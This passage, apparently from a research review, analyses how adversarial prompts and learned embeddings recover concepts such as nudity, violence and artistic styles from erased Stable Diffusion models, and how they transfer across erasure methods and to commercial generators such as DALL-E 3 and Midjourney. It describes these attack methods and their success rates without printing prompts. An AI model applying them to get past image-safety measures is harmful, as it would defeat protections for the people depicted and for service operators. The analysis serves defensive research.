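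The most convincing case of transfer is churches on UCE. Five attempts could raise the no-attack rate to at most 29%, while embeddings learned on ESD reached 83.8%. Embeddings that SubAttack learned on UCE reached 82.7%, so learning them directly on the target model gave no advantage.

Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. When used on ESD, UCE's embeddings produced churches for 42.4% of prompts, barely more than the 39% that five unmodified attempts could reach. Han and colleagues found a similar imbalance between ESD and UCE for Barack Obama's likeness.

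The paper reports that SubAttack transfers better than earlier attacks in almost every comparison. When transferred from ESD to UCE, Concept Inversion produced nudity from only 18.3% of prompts, which is below the no-attack rate. But Concept Inversion had one embedding and one attempt per prompt, while SubAttack had five embeddings. In a separate repeat test on ESD, SubAttack's first embedding succeeded on 61.7% of examples and its first five on 78.0%, so the extra attempts account for part of its lead. For churches, Concept Inversion's single embedding did as well as SubAttack's five when transferred from ESD to SPM (92.8% against 92.0%).

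UnlearnDiffAtk's text prompts transferred less well. On FMN, prompts from ESD produced Van Gogh's style in 12.8% of images and churches in 6.2%, compared with 21.6% and 51.6% without an attack. Tokens that help recover a concept from one erased model can therefore hinder its recovery from another.

### One embedding at four strengths of erasure

*Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, from November 2025, tests a narrower kind of transfer. Its four checkpoints all come from Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of unsafe and safe images. The checkpoints differ in $\beta$, a setting that keeps them closer to the original model when it is larger.

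A nudity embedding learned on the checkpoint with $\beta=500$ replaced SLD's usual safety text in steering the other three checkpoints away from nudity. The table shows how many of 95 adversarial prompts each checkpoint blocked.

| Checkpoint | Usual safety text | Embedding from the same checkpoint | Embedding from $\beta=500$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=250$ | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| $\beta=1000$ | 68 | 94 | 94 |
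| $\beta=2000$ | 46 | 89 | 86 |

The borrowed embedding worked almost as well as each checkpoint's own. Steering away from an embedding should remove nudity only if the checkpoint associates that embedding with nudity, so the association seems to survive across these erasure strengths. But the experiment doesn't show that the borrowed embedding would make the other checkpoints generate nudity. It also can't show transfer between erasure methods, because all four checkpoints come from DUO.

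There is less evidence from the original model. The paper presents a single example, in which v1.4 generated a harmful image when the researchers used the embedding as a prompt.

### From the original model to the erased ones

*M-ErasureBench*, from December 2025, tests the reverse direction. Its black-box setting assumes that an attacker can't see the erased model's weights but can use an unerased model with the same architecture. The researchers therefore learned embeddings on v1.4 and inserted them into models erased with ESD, UCE and Receler. They used ten everyday concepts, such as cats, ships and trucks, and learned each embedding from one image generated by v1.4.

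The table gives the share of images in which an object detector found the concept. In the noisy-image test, the researchers added a little random noise to each reference image before learning its embedding.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's name | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Embedding learned on v1.4 | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learned on v1.4 from a noisy image | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
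| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |

On ESD and UCE, embeddings from the original model worked better than the concept's name but far worse than embeddings from the erased model itself. SubAttack's embeddings from erased models worked almost as well on the original model. The two experiments use different concepts and detectors, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast makes sense, because an embedding that works after erasure will probably work on the original too, while one from the original may be among those that erasure blocked.

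The results with noisy reference images support this explanation. Adding noise raised ESD's rate by 33 percentage points and UCE's by 19. Han and colleagues suggest that a search on the original model tends to settle near the concept's name. If so, noise in the reference image may push the search further from the name. *M-ErasureBench* likewise attributes the increase to a shift in what the embeddings mean, but doesn't measure their distance from the concept's name.

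The effects differed widely between concepts, which the averages don't show. According to the *M-ErasureBench* supplement, embeddings from v1.4 raised UCE's rate for cats from 9% to 62% but lowered its rate for airplanes from 36% to 7%. Noise raised UCE's rate for airplanes to 34% but lowered its rate for ships from 70% to 59%.

Receler resisted the embeddings from v1.4 with or without noise, but embeddings learned on Receler itself still reached 56%. A developer who tested Receler only with inputs from the original model would therefore miss this weakness.

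### Later versions of Stable Diffusion

Zhang and colleagues also ran their ESD prompts on later versions of Stable Diffusion. The percentages for FMN are consistent with a larger denominator than those for the unerased models.

| Model | Share of prompts that produced nudity | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Original v1.4 | 90.27% | 102 of 113 |
| Original v2.0 | 42.48% | 48 of 113 |
| Original v2.1 | About 55% | 62 of 113 |
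| FMN versions of v2.0 and v2.1 | 39% to 49% | 55 to 70 of 142 |

Two changes could explain the drop after v1.4. Version 2.0 replaces OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 text encoder with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. Stability AI also trained this version's denoiser from scratch on data filtered to remove explicit images. The new encoder can change how the model encodes the same tokens, and the filtering leaves fewer examples of nudity in the denoiser's training data.

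The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, but an earlier result suggests that filtering could account for most of the drop. In Gandikota and colleagues' test of ordinary I2P prompts, v2.0 produced 52% as many flagged images as v1.4, compared with 47% for the recovery prompts. This comparison is rough because the prompt sets and detector settings may differ. Running the 113 starting prompts on v2.0 without the extra tokens would give a better one.

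The result for v2.1 also suggests that the training data contributed to the drop. That version keeps the new text encoder, but Stability AI trained the model further on data selected with a looser filter. If the encoder alone had caused the drop, v2.1 should have done no better than v2.0. The difference is only 14 prompts, however, and could partly be due to chance.

The FMN results are weak evidence about erasure because FMN had barely suppressed nudity even in v1.4, and its rates on versions 2.0 and 2.1 are close to those of the unerased models.

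### Why words can cross between encoders

Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v2.0 can take the same text prompt because each converts the text into vectors with its own encoder. The two encoders use the same vocabulary, so a prompt becomes the same sequence of token IDs in both. Each encoder then looks up its own embedding for each ID, which has 768 dimensions in v1.4 and 1,024 in v2.0.

A learned embedding skips this lookup because it is already a list of 768 numbers, but v2.0's encoder can't accept a list of that length. Padding it with zeros wouldn't help, because the two encoders were trained separately and the same position means different things in each. Recovery on v2.0 would require learning either a mapping between the two embedding spaces or a new embedding, and both are forms of refitting.

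A prompt that can be entered in another model may not keep its effect there. UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts are more likely to keep it because they retain the starting text. P4D's newly composed prompts are a harder test, and most of those found on ESD also worked on the negative-prompt model, which runs on v2.0. The optimised words must therefore have some meaning in common across the two encoders.

Other inputs transfer from models closer to v1.4. The *M-ErasureBench* supplement uses v1.5, which has the same architecture as v1.4, to turn images of a concept into starting noise by running the sampler backwards. Given this noise and an empty prompt, erased versions of v1.4 produced the concept in 89.9% of images with ESD, 78.1% with UCE and 90.5% with Receler.

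The starting noise contains 16,384 numbers computed from a picture of the concept, and the sampler can largely rebuild that picture without any text. Because this input supplies much of the concept, the result doesn't show that v1.4 and v1.5 share associations between text and images.

### Does an embedding recover the concept or teach it?

A learned embedding has far fewer numbers than an inverted image, but it could still carry some information that the model lacks. Transfer without refitting seems to be evidence against this. If an embedding learned on ESD supplied the concept by exploiting details of ESD's altered weights, it should fail on a model without those alterations. SubAttack's embeddings usually work on v1.4, so they can't depend only on what erasure changed.

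But all these models descend from v1.4. The erased models in SubAttack's transfer tests also keep its text encoder, and their denoisers began with its weights. Suppose an embedding made v1.4 draw an object absent from its training data by combining shapes and textures it had already learned. It might also work on models erased with ESD and UCE, because they inherited those shapes and textures. Transfer between related models therefore shows that an embedding relies on something they share, which could be the concept itself or only the parts needed to assemble it.

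Pham and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an experiment that used Textual Inversion on v1.4 to learn four film characters. Searches of LAION-5B, a large public collection of captioned images, found many images of Sonic and Miles Morales but few or none of Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099. The learned embeddings reproduced the two common characters much better. This suggests that an embedding works best when the model already knows the concept, although four characters are a small sample and some may be harder to draw.

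Their results for objects are mixed. When the prompt named a cassette player, the original model produced a recognisable one in only 6.4% of images. Embeddings learned from photographs on seven erased models scored between 2.4% and 9.4%, so the photographs didn't teach the models to draw cassette players that the classifier would accept. But an embedding learned on ESD produced recognisable churches in 87.4% of images, compared with 79.6% for the original model when prompted by name. In a human study of artistic styles, people also rated images from learned embeddings as closer to the artists' work than images from the original model. The example pictures may therefore have added detail that the concept's name doesn't convey.

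A text prompt can give a model much less new information than a learned embedding can. Five tokens from CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 entries carry at most 78 bits, or about ten bytes, which is far too little to describe a particular face or painting style from scratch. They can still direct a model to combine concepts it has already learned, as "dumpster" and "landfill" might do for a garbage truck. A text prompt that recovers an erased concept is therefore stronger evidence than a successful learned embedding that the necessary knowledge was already in the model, even if it was stored under several related concepts.

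One experiment would help settle whether the transfer of embeddings to the original model is evidence of recovery. Researchers would learn embeddings on erased models for characters that v1.4 has never seen, then try them on the original. If these transferred as well as embeddings for erased concepts, transfer would be little evidence of recovery.

Another experiment would test SubAttack outside the v1.4 family. SubAttack's first embedding is a set of weights on ordinary tokens, so researchers could apply the same weights to v2.0's embeddings and get a vector of the right length without learning a new one. Because v2.0's denoiser doesn't descend from v1.4's, success couldn't come from inherited denoiser weights and would suggest that the mixture of words carries the concept by itself. Failure would be harder to interpret because the new encoder might not combine embeddings in the same way.

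## Why one prompt defeats several erasure methods

At least four hypotheses could explain why a prompt found on one erased model works on others. More than one may be true, but they make different predictions.

Most erasure methods leave the text encoder unchanged, so the denoisers in these erased models all receive the same vectors for a given prompt. If this shared encoder is why prompts transfer, a search that uses only the encoder should find prompts that work on all of these models, and those prompts should lose their effect on a model with a different encoder.

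The narrow-edit explanation is that each method changes how the model responds to the concept's name and similar text, but little else. If so, a prompt should recover the concept when its text vectors differ enough from the ones the developer erased. Prompts should also transfer less well to methods that erase many inputs for the same concept.

According to the retained-content explanation, the denoiser can still draw the concept, and erasure has only blocked some of the text that leads to it. If so, the concept should come back without any special text, for example when an erased model completes a partly generated image. Recovery prompts should also fail on a model that has really lost the concept.

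A recovery prompt may work by describing the concept in other words, such as "a striped horse" for a zebra. Any capable generator should respond to such a description, whatever its encoder, so the same prompt could work on several erased models even if they share no flaw. If so, concepts that are hard to describe should also be hard to recover.

### A search that uses only the text encoder

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, tested whether the encoder alone is enough to find recovery prompts. They began with $N$ pairs of prompts, in which one prompt $P_i^{+}$ contains the concept and the other, $P_i^{-}$, is otherwise similar but doesn't. With $f$ for the text encoder, they averaged the differences:

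$$\hat c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(P_i^{+})-f(P_i^{-})\right]$$

Averaging cancels much of what is particular to each pair and leaves a direction that stands for the concept. Ring-A-Bell adds this direction to the encoding of a starting prompt $P$, with strength $\eta$, and looks for vocabulary tokens whose encoding comes close to the result:

$$\min_{\hat P}\;\left\|f(\hat P)-\left(f(P)+\eta\,\hat c\right)\right\|^2$$

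Ring-A-Bell's search for prompts never runs a denoiser. Hsu and colleagues started from 95 nudity prompts and 250 violence prompts from I2P and tested the resulting prompts on several protected models, with one image per prompt. In the table, each arrow goes from the rate with the starting prompts to the rate with Ring-A-Bell's prompts. Each rate is computed over the full set of prompts, so these aren't transfer rates.

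| Model | Nudity | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.63% → 93.68% | 60.4% → 96.4% |
| ESD | 12.63% → 35.79% | 42.4% → 54.0% |
| SLD-Max | 2.11% → 42.11% | 16.0% → 19.2% |
| SLD-Strong | 12.63% → 61.05% | 20.8% → 50.0% |
| SLD-Medium | 30.53% → 91.58% | 34.0% → 76.4% |
| Negative prompt | 4.21% → 34.74% | 28.0% → 80.0% |
| CA | 58.95% → 89.47% | 62.0% → 97.6% |
| FMN | 37.89% → 68.42% | 50.4% → 79.6% |

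Both rates rose on every protected model, as the shared-encoder explanation predicts. The results for CA and FMN add little evidence, because neither method had effectively removed nudity or violence in the first place, according to Hsu and colleagues. They didn't test UCE.

But these models all share the same encoder, so it can't explain why their results differ so much. The three SLD models also share every denoiser weight, yet their nudity rates range from 42% to 92%. For violence, the search added only 8 successes out of 250 on SLD-Max. In Han and colleagues' later test, Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts never worked on UCE, which also keeps the original encoder.

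Access to the encoder doesn't guarantee success either. Hsu and colleagues also tried QF-Attack, an earlier encoder-only method that adds a few characters to a prompt to cancel chosen words, such as words for clothing. It lowered ESD's nudity rate from 12.63% to 6.32% and barely changed the original model's. Ring-A-Bell probably does better because it adds a direction for the concept itself.

Hsu and colleagues explain their results in a way that is closer to the narrow-edit explanation. They reason that safety methods break or filter the link between a concept and its most relevant words, but may leave less obvious links intact. The encoder helps a searcher find text that uses the remaining links, but that text recovers the concept only if the denoiser still responds to it.

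Evidence from models with other encoders is hard to interpret. Recovery prompts were less effective on Stable Diffusion v2.0, but its developers had changed both the encoder and the training data. Some methods edit the encoder itself. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that AdvUnlearn resisted attacks best when it erased concepts in the encoder, though AdvUnlearn also trains against adversarial prompts.

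### How far a UCE edit reaches

For UCE, the narrow-edit explanation follows from the algebra. Let $M$ be the sum of the outer products of all the erased and preserved vectors, $M=CC^T+PP^T$. Then $PP^T=M-CC^T$, and UCE's solution becomes

$$WM=V^*C^T+W^{\mathrm{old}}(M-CC^T)=W^{\mathrm{old}}M+(V^*-W^{\mathrm{old}}C)\,C^T$$

Multiplying on the right by $M^{-1}$ gives the change in the weights:

$$W-W^{\mathrm{old}}=(V^*-W^{\mathrm{old}}C)\,C^TM^{-1}$$

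For any text vector $u$, the layer's output therefore changes by

$$(W-W^{\mathrm{old}})\,u=\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{erased}}(v^*_c-W^{\mathrm{old}}c)\,(c^TM^{-1}u)$$

The first bracket is the full edit for an erased vector $c$, which changes the output for $c$ from its old value to the target $v^*_c$. The second is the edit weight, a single number that sets how much of that edit applies to $u$. Gandikota and colleagues derive the same matrix expression in the appendix to the UCE paper, where they show that UCE generalises MEMIT, a method for editing language models.

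For example, suppose the developer erases $c=(1,0)$ and preserves $p=(0,1)$. Then $M$ is the identity matrix, and the edit weight of $u$ is its first coordinate. A recovery prompt with the vector $u=(0.2,\,0.98)$ receives only a fifth of the edit.

This doesn't mean that the prompt keeps four-fifths of the concept. Written out in full, the layer's output for $u$ changes as follows:

$$0.2\,W^{\mathrm{old}}c+0.98\,W^{\mathrm{old}}p\;\;\longrightarrow\;\;0.2\,v^*+0.98\,W^{\mathrm{old}}p$$

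UCE completely replaces the part of $u$ along the erased vector, so if the prompt still produces the concept, the rest of $u$ must be responsible. The algebra explains how a prompt can avoid the edit, but not why text so unlike the concept's name produces the concept.

Preserving a vector that overlaps with the erased one can even reverse the edit. If the developer preserves $p=(0.6,\,0.8)$ instead, the edit weight of $u$ becomes

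$$c^TM^{-1}u=0.2-0.75\times0.98\approx-0.54$$

The output for $u$ now moves away from the target and towards the erased vector's old output. These numbers are invented, so they show only that a reversal can happen.

Stable Diffusion v1.4's text vectors have 768 dimensions, so after UCE erases a single vector, the edit has no effect on any text vector in a 767-dimensional subspace. Erasing more vectors covers more directions but also spreads the edit to other concepts. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists, they had to preserve 500 or more others to keep nearby styles almost unchanged. Preserving a vector also partly protects similar text from the edit, which could help a recovery prompt.

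The formula is exact for each layer's keys and values, but a real prompt is more complicated than the example. When a name has several tokens, UCE aligns its edit on the last one. The encoder's vector for that token depends on the words before it, so the same name can have a different edit weight in a longer prompt. Cross-attention then combines the vectors for the whole prompt nonlinearly, so a fifth of the edit doesn't mean a fifth of the effect on the picture.

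UCE also adds a preserved vector along each of the 768 coordinate axes to make $M$ invertible. If these are the only preserved vectors, the edit moves the output for a single erased vector $c$ a fraction $\|c\|^2/(1+\|c\|^2)$ of the way to its target. This fraction is half for a vector of length 1 and 99% for one of length 10, so the added vectors have little effect when the text vectors are long.

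### A looser version in ESD and SLD

ESD has no closed-form solution, but its training is also tied to chosen text, because it sets a new target only for the concept's caption. *CRCE* (2025) calls this a key limitation, because ESD doesn't account for semantically related concepts.

In ESD-x, a single training step behaves much like UCE. Suppose $W$ is a key or value matrix, $c$ is a text vector from the caption and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output $Wc$. A plain gradient step of size $r$ changes the output for another text vector $u$ by

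$$\Delta W\,u=-r\,g\,(c^Tu)$$

The effect again depends on the overlap with $c$.

This parallel is less exact for three reasons. ESD uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales the update to each weight separately. The caption produces many vectors, including one for the marker that opens every prompt, so training on one caption affects all prompts to some extent. ESD-x tunes all of cross-attention, including weights that act on image features regardless of the prompt.

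ESD-u spreads the erasure further because it changes layers that don't take the text as direct input. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt included the word, but self-attention, which relates parts of the image to each other, contributed in both cases. If the narrow-edit explanation is right, ESD-u should be harder than ESD-x to defeat with different text.

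In SLD, the fixed point is the safety text, which by default lists 20 kinds of content, including nudity, violence and drug use. Schramowski and colleagues intend SLD's threshold test to pick out the elements of the latent where the prompt leads towards unwanted content. The correction then pushes away from what the model predicts for the safety text. If a recovery prompt produces nudity in a way the safety text doesn't capture, the correction may miss it.

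This test measures closeness only roughly because it depends on which prediction is larger. An element where the prompt's prediction is far below the safety text's still receives a correction. Schramowski and colleagues recommend multiplying the gap between the predictions by 100 to 3,000, so a gap of 0.01 is enough to reach the cap, and SLD's response is nearly all or nothing.

ESD, SLD and negative prompts also all steer away from a concept. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) speculates that this is why they have trouble reducing nudity below a certain level. Steering away may also explain some of the transfer between these methods. But Han and colleagues' dog prompts also transferred from ESD to UCE and CA, which steer towards a chosen replacement instead.

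### Avoiding a concept or removing it

Researchers can test a prediction of the retained-content explanation without recovery prompts. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes models that avoid a concept from models in which it has been removed. A model that avoids a concept has learned to generate something else when a prompt names it, but may still have its knowledge of the concept. The NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper describes removal as lowering the model's unconditional likelihood of generating the concept, which is its likelihood without a prompt.

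They call the first mechanism "guidance-based avoidance". The term refers to the effect on the model and isn't limited to guidance-based erasure such as SLD. They also apply it to ESD and UCE, which change the weights.

Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on ten kinds of object and three artistic styles, using Stable Diffusion v1.4. Besides ESD, UCE and RECE, they included three methods that go further:

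- Gradient ascent trains the model to make the concept less likely.
- Task-vector editing trains the denoiser to draw the concept more often, then moves the weights in the opposite direction.
- STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and fine-tunes the model to resist them.

The next table uses figures from the May 2025 preprint to show the share of images in which a classifier recognised the concept. In the completion test, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model finished the image.

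| Method | Concept's name | UnlearnDiffAtk prompt | Learned embedding | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
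| Task-vector editing | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

The completion results are the strongest evidence that erased models keep the visual content. After a tenth of the denoising steps, UCE, ESD and RECE completed at least 32% of the images as the erased concept, compared with 78% for the original model.

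A half-made image already contains some information about the concept, so the original model might have largely determined the result. The model erased with gradient ascent is a useful control because it started from the same kind of half-made images and finished only 1.1% of them as the concept. Gradient ascent also damaged the model's other abilities, but the model could still draw unrelated concepts about half the time, so general damage is unlikely to explain such a low rate.

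### Retained content isn't enough

Comparing UCE with RECE helps separate the effect of retained content from the effect of narrow edits. Both methods edit cross-attention in closed form, and they erased the concept about equally well when the prompt named it. Their completion rates after five steps were also similar, so both models seem to have kept much of the visual content. But UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts worked on UCE 26.8% of the time and on RECE only 7.2% of the time.

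The main difference is that RECE looks for embeddings that still produce the concept and erases those too. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* runs this search for three rounds. Covering more inputs made the model much harder to defeat with text, even though it could still generate the concept. The narrow-edit explanation predicts this result, and retained content alone can't explain it.

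Learned embeddings still recovered the concept from RECE in 58.2% of images, not far below the 71.2% for UCE. Perhaps the search over continuous vectors found embeddings that RECE's extra edits had missed.

ESD-u also resisted both kinds of search better than ESD-x, as the narrow-edit explanation predicts. The gap was much larger for learned embeddings (31.8% against 65.9%) than for text prompts (16.6% against 21.0%).

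Task-vector editing is evidence against the shared-encoder explanation. It changes only the denoiser and leaves the original encoder in place, but learned embeddings recovered the concept in just 6.2% of images. An unchanged encoder therefore isn't enough to make a model easy to defeat.

These comparisons don't test transfer because Lu and colleagues ran a new search on each erased model. Their averages also cover only 13 concepts.

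### Other signs that the content remains

Adding noise during sampling can also bring an erased concept back. Lu and colleagues report that models erased with ESD and UCE produced the erased concepts close to 0% of the time with the standard deterministic sampler, which adds no new noise after the first step. Two ordinary samplers that add noise along the way raised the rate to between 13% and 21%. A test with even more noise raised it to 27.7% for ESD-u, 30.7% for ESD-x and 21.9% for UCE.

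For that last test, the researchers ran the model several times and kept the image that best matched the concept. This selection could explain UCE's small gain over the ordinary samplers. But a common change of sampler was enough to produce the increase from nearly zero, with the same prompt.

Lu and colleagues also had the models fill in a missing part of a picture. The classification rates are hard to use because the classifier scored the whole image, including the part that already showed the concept. Even gradient ascent scored 61.7%. Individual pictures are more informative. The model edited with a task vector resisted learned embeddings but could still fill in a recognisable part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

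The distinction between avoidance and removal is blurry. STEREO's completion rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the model received images after ten steps instead of five. Extra noise also recovered a church from models on which the optimised inputs had failed, including the STEREO and gradient ascent models.

Lu and colleagues also looked for signs of removal in the images each model generates in place of the concept. Gradient ascent and task-vector editing tended to settle on one nearby alternative, while ESD produced more varied images. They accept that this test can fail, because a model that avoids a concept may also replace it consistently. UCE and CA would probably do so, since the developer chooses the replacement.

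Gandikota, David Bau and their colleagues originally said that ESD removes concepts permanently, but Gandikota and Bau later helped show that it behaves more like avoidance. *Not All Steps Matter* (2026) likewise reports, in its review of earlier work, that many erasure methods avoid concepts without destroying them.

SLD (Schramowski et al.) leaves the model's weights unchanged, so no test is needed to show that the content remains. The method depends on that content, because it uses the model's own knowledge of inappropriate material to steer away from it.

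### Describing the concept in other words

Ring-A-Bell's results on the original model support the description explanation. That model had no erasure to overcome, but the search raised its nudity rate from 52.63% to 93.68%. The new prompts must have expressed nudity more strongly than the old ones, which probably accounts for part of the increase on the erased models too. SubAttack's readable mixtures of related words also support this explanation, as do the failures of text searches on particular faces.

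But a prompt that describes the concept well can still fail on an erased model. Ring-A-Bell's prompts produced nudity 89 times out of 95 on the original model and 34 times on ESD, so ESD blocked at least 55 of the 89 prompts that worked on the original.

Hsu and colleagues also replaced Ring-A-Bell's usual optimiser, a genetic algorithm, with PeZ and kept the same encoder target.

| Model | Nudity, genetic algorithm | Nudity, PeZ |
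|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.68% | 93.68% |
| ESD | 35.79% | 11.58% |
| SLD-Max | 42.11% | 37.89% |
| SLD-Strong | 61.05% | 54.74% |
| Negative prompt | 34.74% | 56.84% |

The genetic algorithm's prompts and PeZ's prompts did equally well on the original model. On ESD, the genetic algorithm's prompts worked three times as often as PeZ's, but PeZ's did much better against a negative prompt. With 95 prompts in each set, both gaps are too large to be chance.

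The reversal suggests that a prompt's success depends on how its wording interacts with a particular erasure method, as well as on how strongly it describes nudity. If the prompts differed only in strength, one set should have been at least as good as the other against every method. The reversal also counts against the shared-encoder explanation, because both sets came from the same encoder and objective.

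The violence results don't show this reversal. PeZ's prompts worked less often on the original model (65.2% against 96.4%) and on every protected model, so a difference in strength could explain most of the pattern.

The description explanation also doesn't easily account for random text. Zhang and colleagues recovered nudity from 53 more prompts on ESD by adding random tokens, which don't describe anything in particular. The starting prompts may have already described the scene well enough, and the extra tokens may have moved their text vectors away from the ones ESD had learned to suppress.

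A descriptive prompt and a narrow edit can together allow an erased concept to return. In the two-dimensional UCE example, a prompt brings the concept back only if the part of its vector that the edit doesn't affect still leads to the concept. Words that describe the concept without naming it could supply that part, but the denoiser must still be able to draw the concept.

### How well each explanation fits

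| Explanation | Observations that fit | Observations that don't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder | Ring-A-Bell's prompts worked on many protected models without a search on any of them. Recovery prompts were less effective on Stable Diffusion v2.0. | Success rates varied widely among models with the same encoder. Task-vector editing resisted learned embeddings with the encoder unchanged. |
| Narrow edit | UCE's edit shrinks as text overlaps less with the erased vectors. RECE resisted text prompts much better than UCE did, and ESD-u resisted better than ESD-x. | It can't explain why text far from the name produces the concept. UCE resisted most of the nudity embeddings that worked on other models. |
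| Retained content | UCE, ESD and RECE finished many half-made images as the erased concept. Ordinary random sampling also brought concepts back. | RECE kept much of the content but resisted most text prompts. Retained content alone doesn't predict which prompts will transfer or why transfer is often uneven. |
| Description | Ring-A-Bell's prompts also worked better on the original model. SubAttack used readable related words, and text searches failed on particular faces. | Two sets of prompts that were equally strong on the original model gave opposite results on ESD and with a negative prompt. Random tokens recovered nudity from ESD. |

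The explanation that best fits the results is that the denoiser can still draw the concept, and each method's edits are too narrow to block every prompt that leads to it. The remaining prompts work partly by describing the concept, and the shared encoder makes them easier to reuse on related models.

An experiment with matched prompts could separate the four explanations. Researchers would collect a few hundred prompts for one concept, including plain descriptions and optimised text, and keep those that work equally often on unerased Stable Diffusion v1.4. They would run these prompts on an unerased generator with a different encoder and training data. They would then erase the concept from v1.4 separately with UCE, RECE and task-vector editing, and run the prompts on each version with the same seeds.

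For UCE, the researchers could calculate the edit weights for every prompt in advance. If narrow edits explain transfer, prompts with low edit weights should work more often on UCE, and most prompts should fail on RECE. If description is enough, the edit weights shouldn't matter, and success on the second generator should predict success on all three erased models. If the shared encoder explains transfer, prompts should work on all three erased models but fail on the second generator. If transfer depends on retained content, prompts should work on both UCE and RECE, whatever their edit weights, and fail after task-vector editing.

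## Transfer to commercial image generators

Researchers have also tried recovery prompts on commercial image generators, whose weights and safety systems they usually can't inspect. Chin and colleagues took the P4D-K nudity prompts that had worked on all four of their protected models and entered them into OpenAI's DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor to the Stable Diffusion models. They accessed DALL-E 3 and Midjourney in March 2024. The counts and intervals in this table are estimates from the published percentages.

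| System | Prompts that produced nudity | Approximate count | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 8.77% | 10 of 114 | 5–15% |
| Midjourney | 30.70% | 35 of 114 | 23–40% |
| SDXL | 56.14% | 64 of 114 | 47–65% |

There is no public evidence that the developers had erased nudity from any of these systems. The percentages therefore measure how often the prompts produced nudity, but not how often they recovered an erased concept.

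Chin and colleagues don't state how many prompts they used, but 114 is the smallest number that fits all three percentages. The share of universal prompts they report implies a slightly larger set of 121 to 123. If they also tried the extra seven to nine prompts and all of them failed, the rates would fall by about four percentage points at most.

The number of images per prompt could matter much more. Chin and colleagues allowed three images per prompt on the open models but don't say how many they allowed on the commercial services. Midjourney normally returns four images at a time. A system that produced nudity in 8.77% of single images would succeed on about 31% of prompts with four independent tries, which is almost exactly Midjourney's rate. The gap between DALL-E 3 and Midjourney is too large to be sampling error, but it could come from counting a different number of images per prompt.

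The results also lack a success rate for the original prompts without the added tokens. P4D-K prompts keep the original wording, which had already produced nudity on unerased Stable Diffusion, so many of them might have worked on Midjourney anyway. Chin and colleagues see the Midjourney result as evidence that the prompts work across different architectures, since Midjourney isn't part of the Stable Diffusion family. The universal P4D-N prompts, which contain none of the original wording, would have tested this claim better.

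### SDXL is an open model

Chin and colleagues list SDXL as closed-source, but Stability AI released its weights in 2023, so anyone can run it without a service's filters. The researchers don't say whether they ran the model themselves or used a hosted version.

SDXL has two text encoders, one of which is the CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder that Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses. This may help explain why the prompts worked more often on SDXL than on the other two systems. The way Chin and colleagues selected the prompts may also have helped, because every universal prompt had already worked on the negative-prompt model, which runs on Stable Diffusion v2.0 and has an OpenCLIP encoder. SDXL's other encoder is a larger OpenCLIP model, so the selection favoured prompts that work with both kinds of encoder.

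But SDXL may also have scored higher because it had weaker filters, or none. If it had none, the failures are more informative than the successes, because about 44% of the prompts had defeated four protected models and still didn't produce nudity on an unprotected one. Those prompts may have depended on details of the older models, or SDXL may be less likely to generate nudity in general.

### What a service adds to its model

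A commercial service can add safety measures at several points. Before training, the developer can remove unwanted images from the data, which gives the model fewer examples to learn from. A prompt filter can reject a request before the model makes an image. A language model may also rewrite the prompt, as happens with DALL-E 3, so the exact tokens a search found may never reach the image model. After generation, a classifier can check the image and block it.

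In the Ring-A-Bell paper, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues report, citing a third-party guide, that DALL-E 2 checked both prompts and images and had adult content filtered from its training data. They write that the safety mechanisms of popular services are generally unclear, but assume that these services run at least one check on finished images.

The success rate on a service combines the effects of all these measures. Let $a$ be the share of prompts that pass the prompt filter, $m$ the share of those for which the model draws the concept, and $b$ the share of the resulting images that pass the image check. With one image per prompt, the success rate is

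$$q = a\,m\,b$$

For DALL-E 3, $q$ was 8.77%. The model might have drawn nudity every time while the filters stopped 91% of the attempts, or it might have drawn nudity only 8.77% of the time with no filtering. Prompt rewriting, filtered training data and concept erasure would all lower $m$. Chin and colleagues write that DALL-E 3 refused some prompts and was "effectively erasing" nudity from most outputs, but they don't report how many of the failures were refusals. Their phrase describes the images and isn't evidence about how OpenAI built the system.

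Tsai and colleagues ran Ring-A-Bell's prompts on two open models, the original Stable Diffusion and ESD, with and without a filter that checks finished images. Their experiment shows how easily such a filter could be mistaken for erasure.

| Model | Nudity, no image check | Nudity, image check | Violence, no image check | Violence, image check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.68% | 30.53% | 96.4% | 82.8% |
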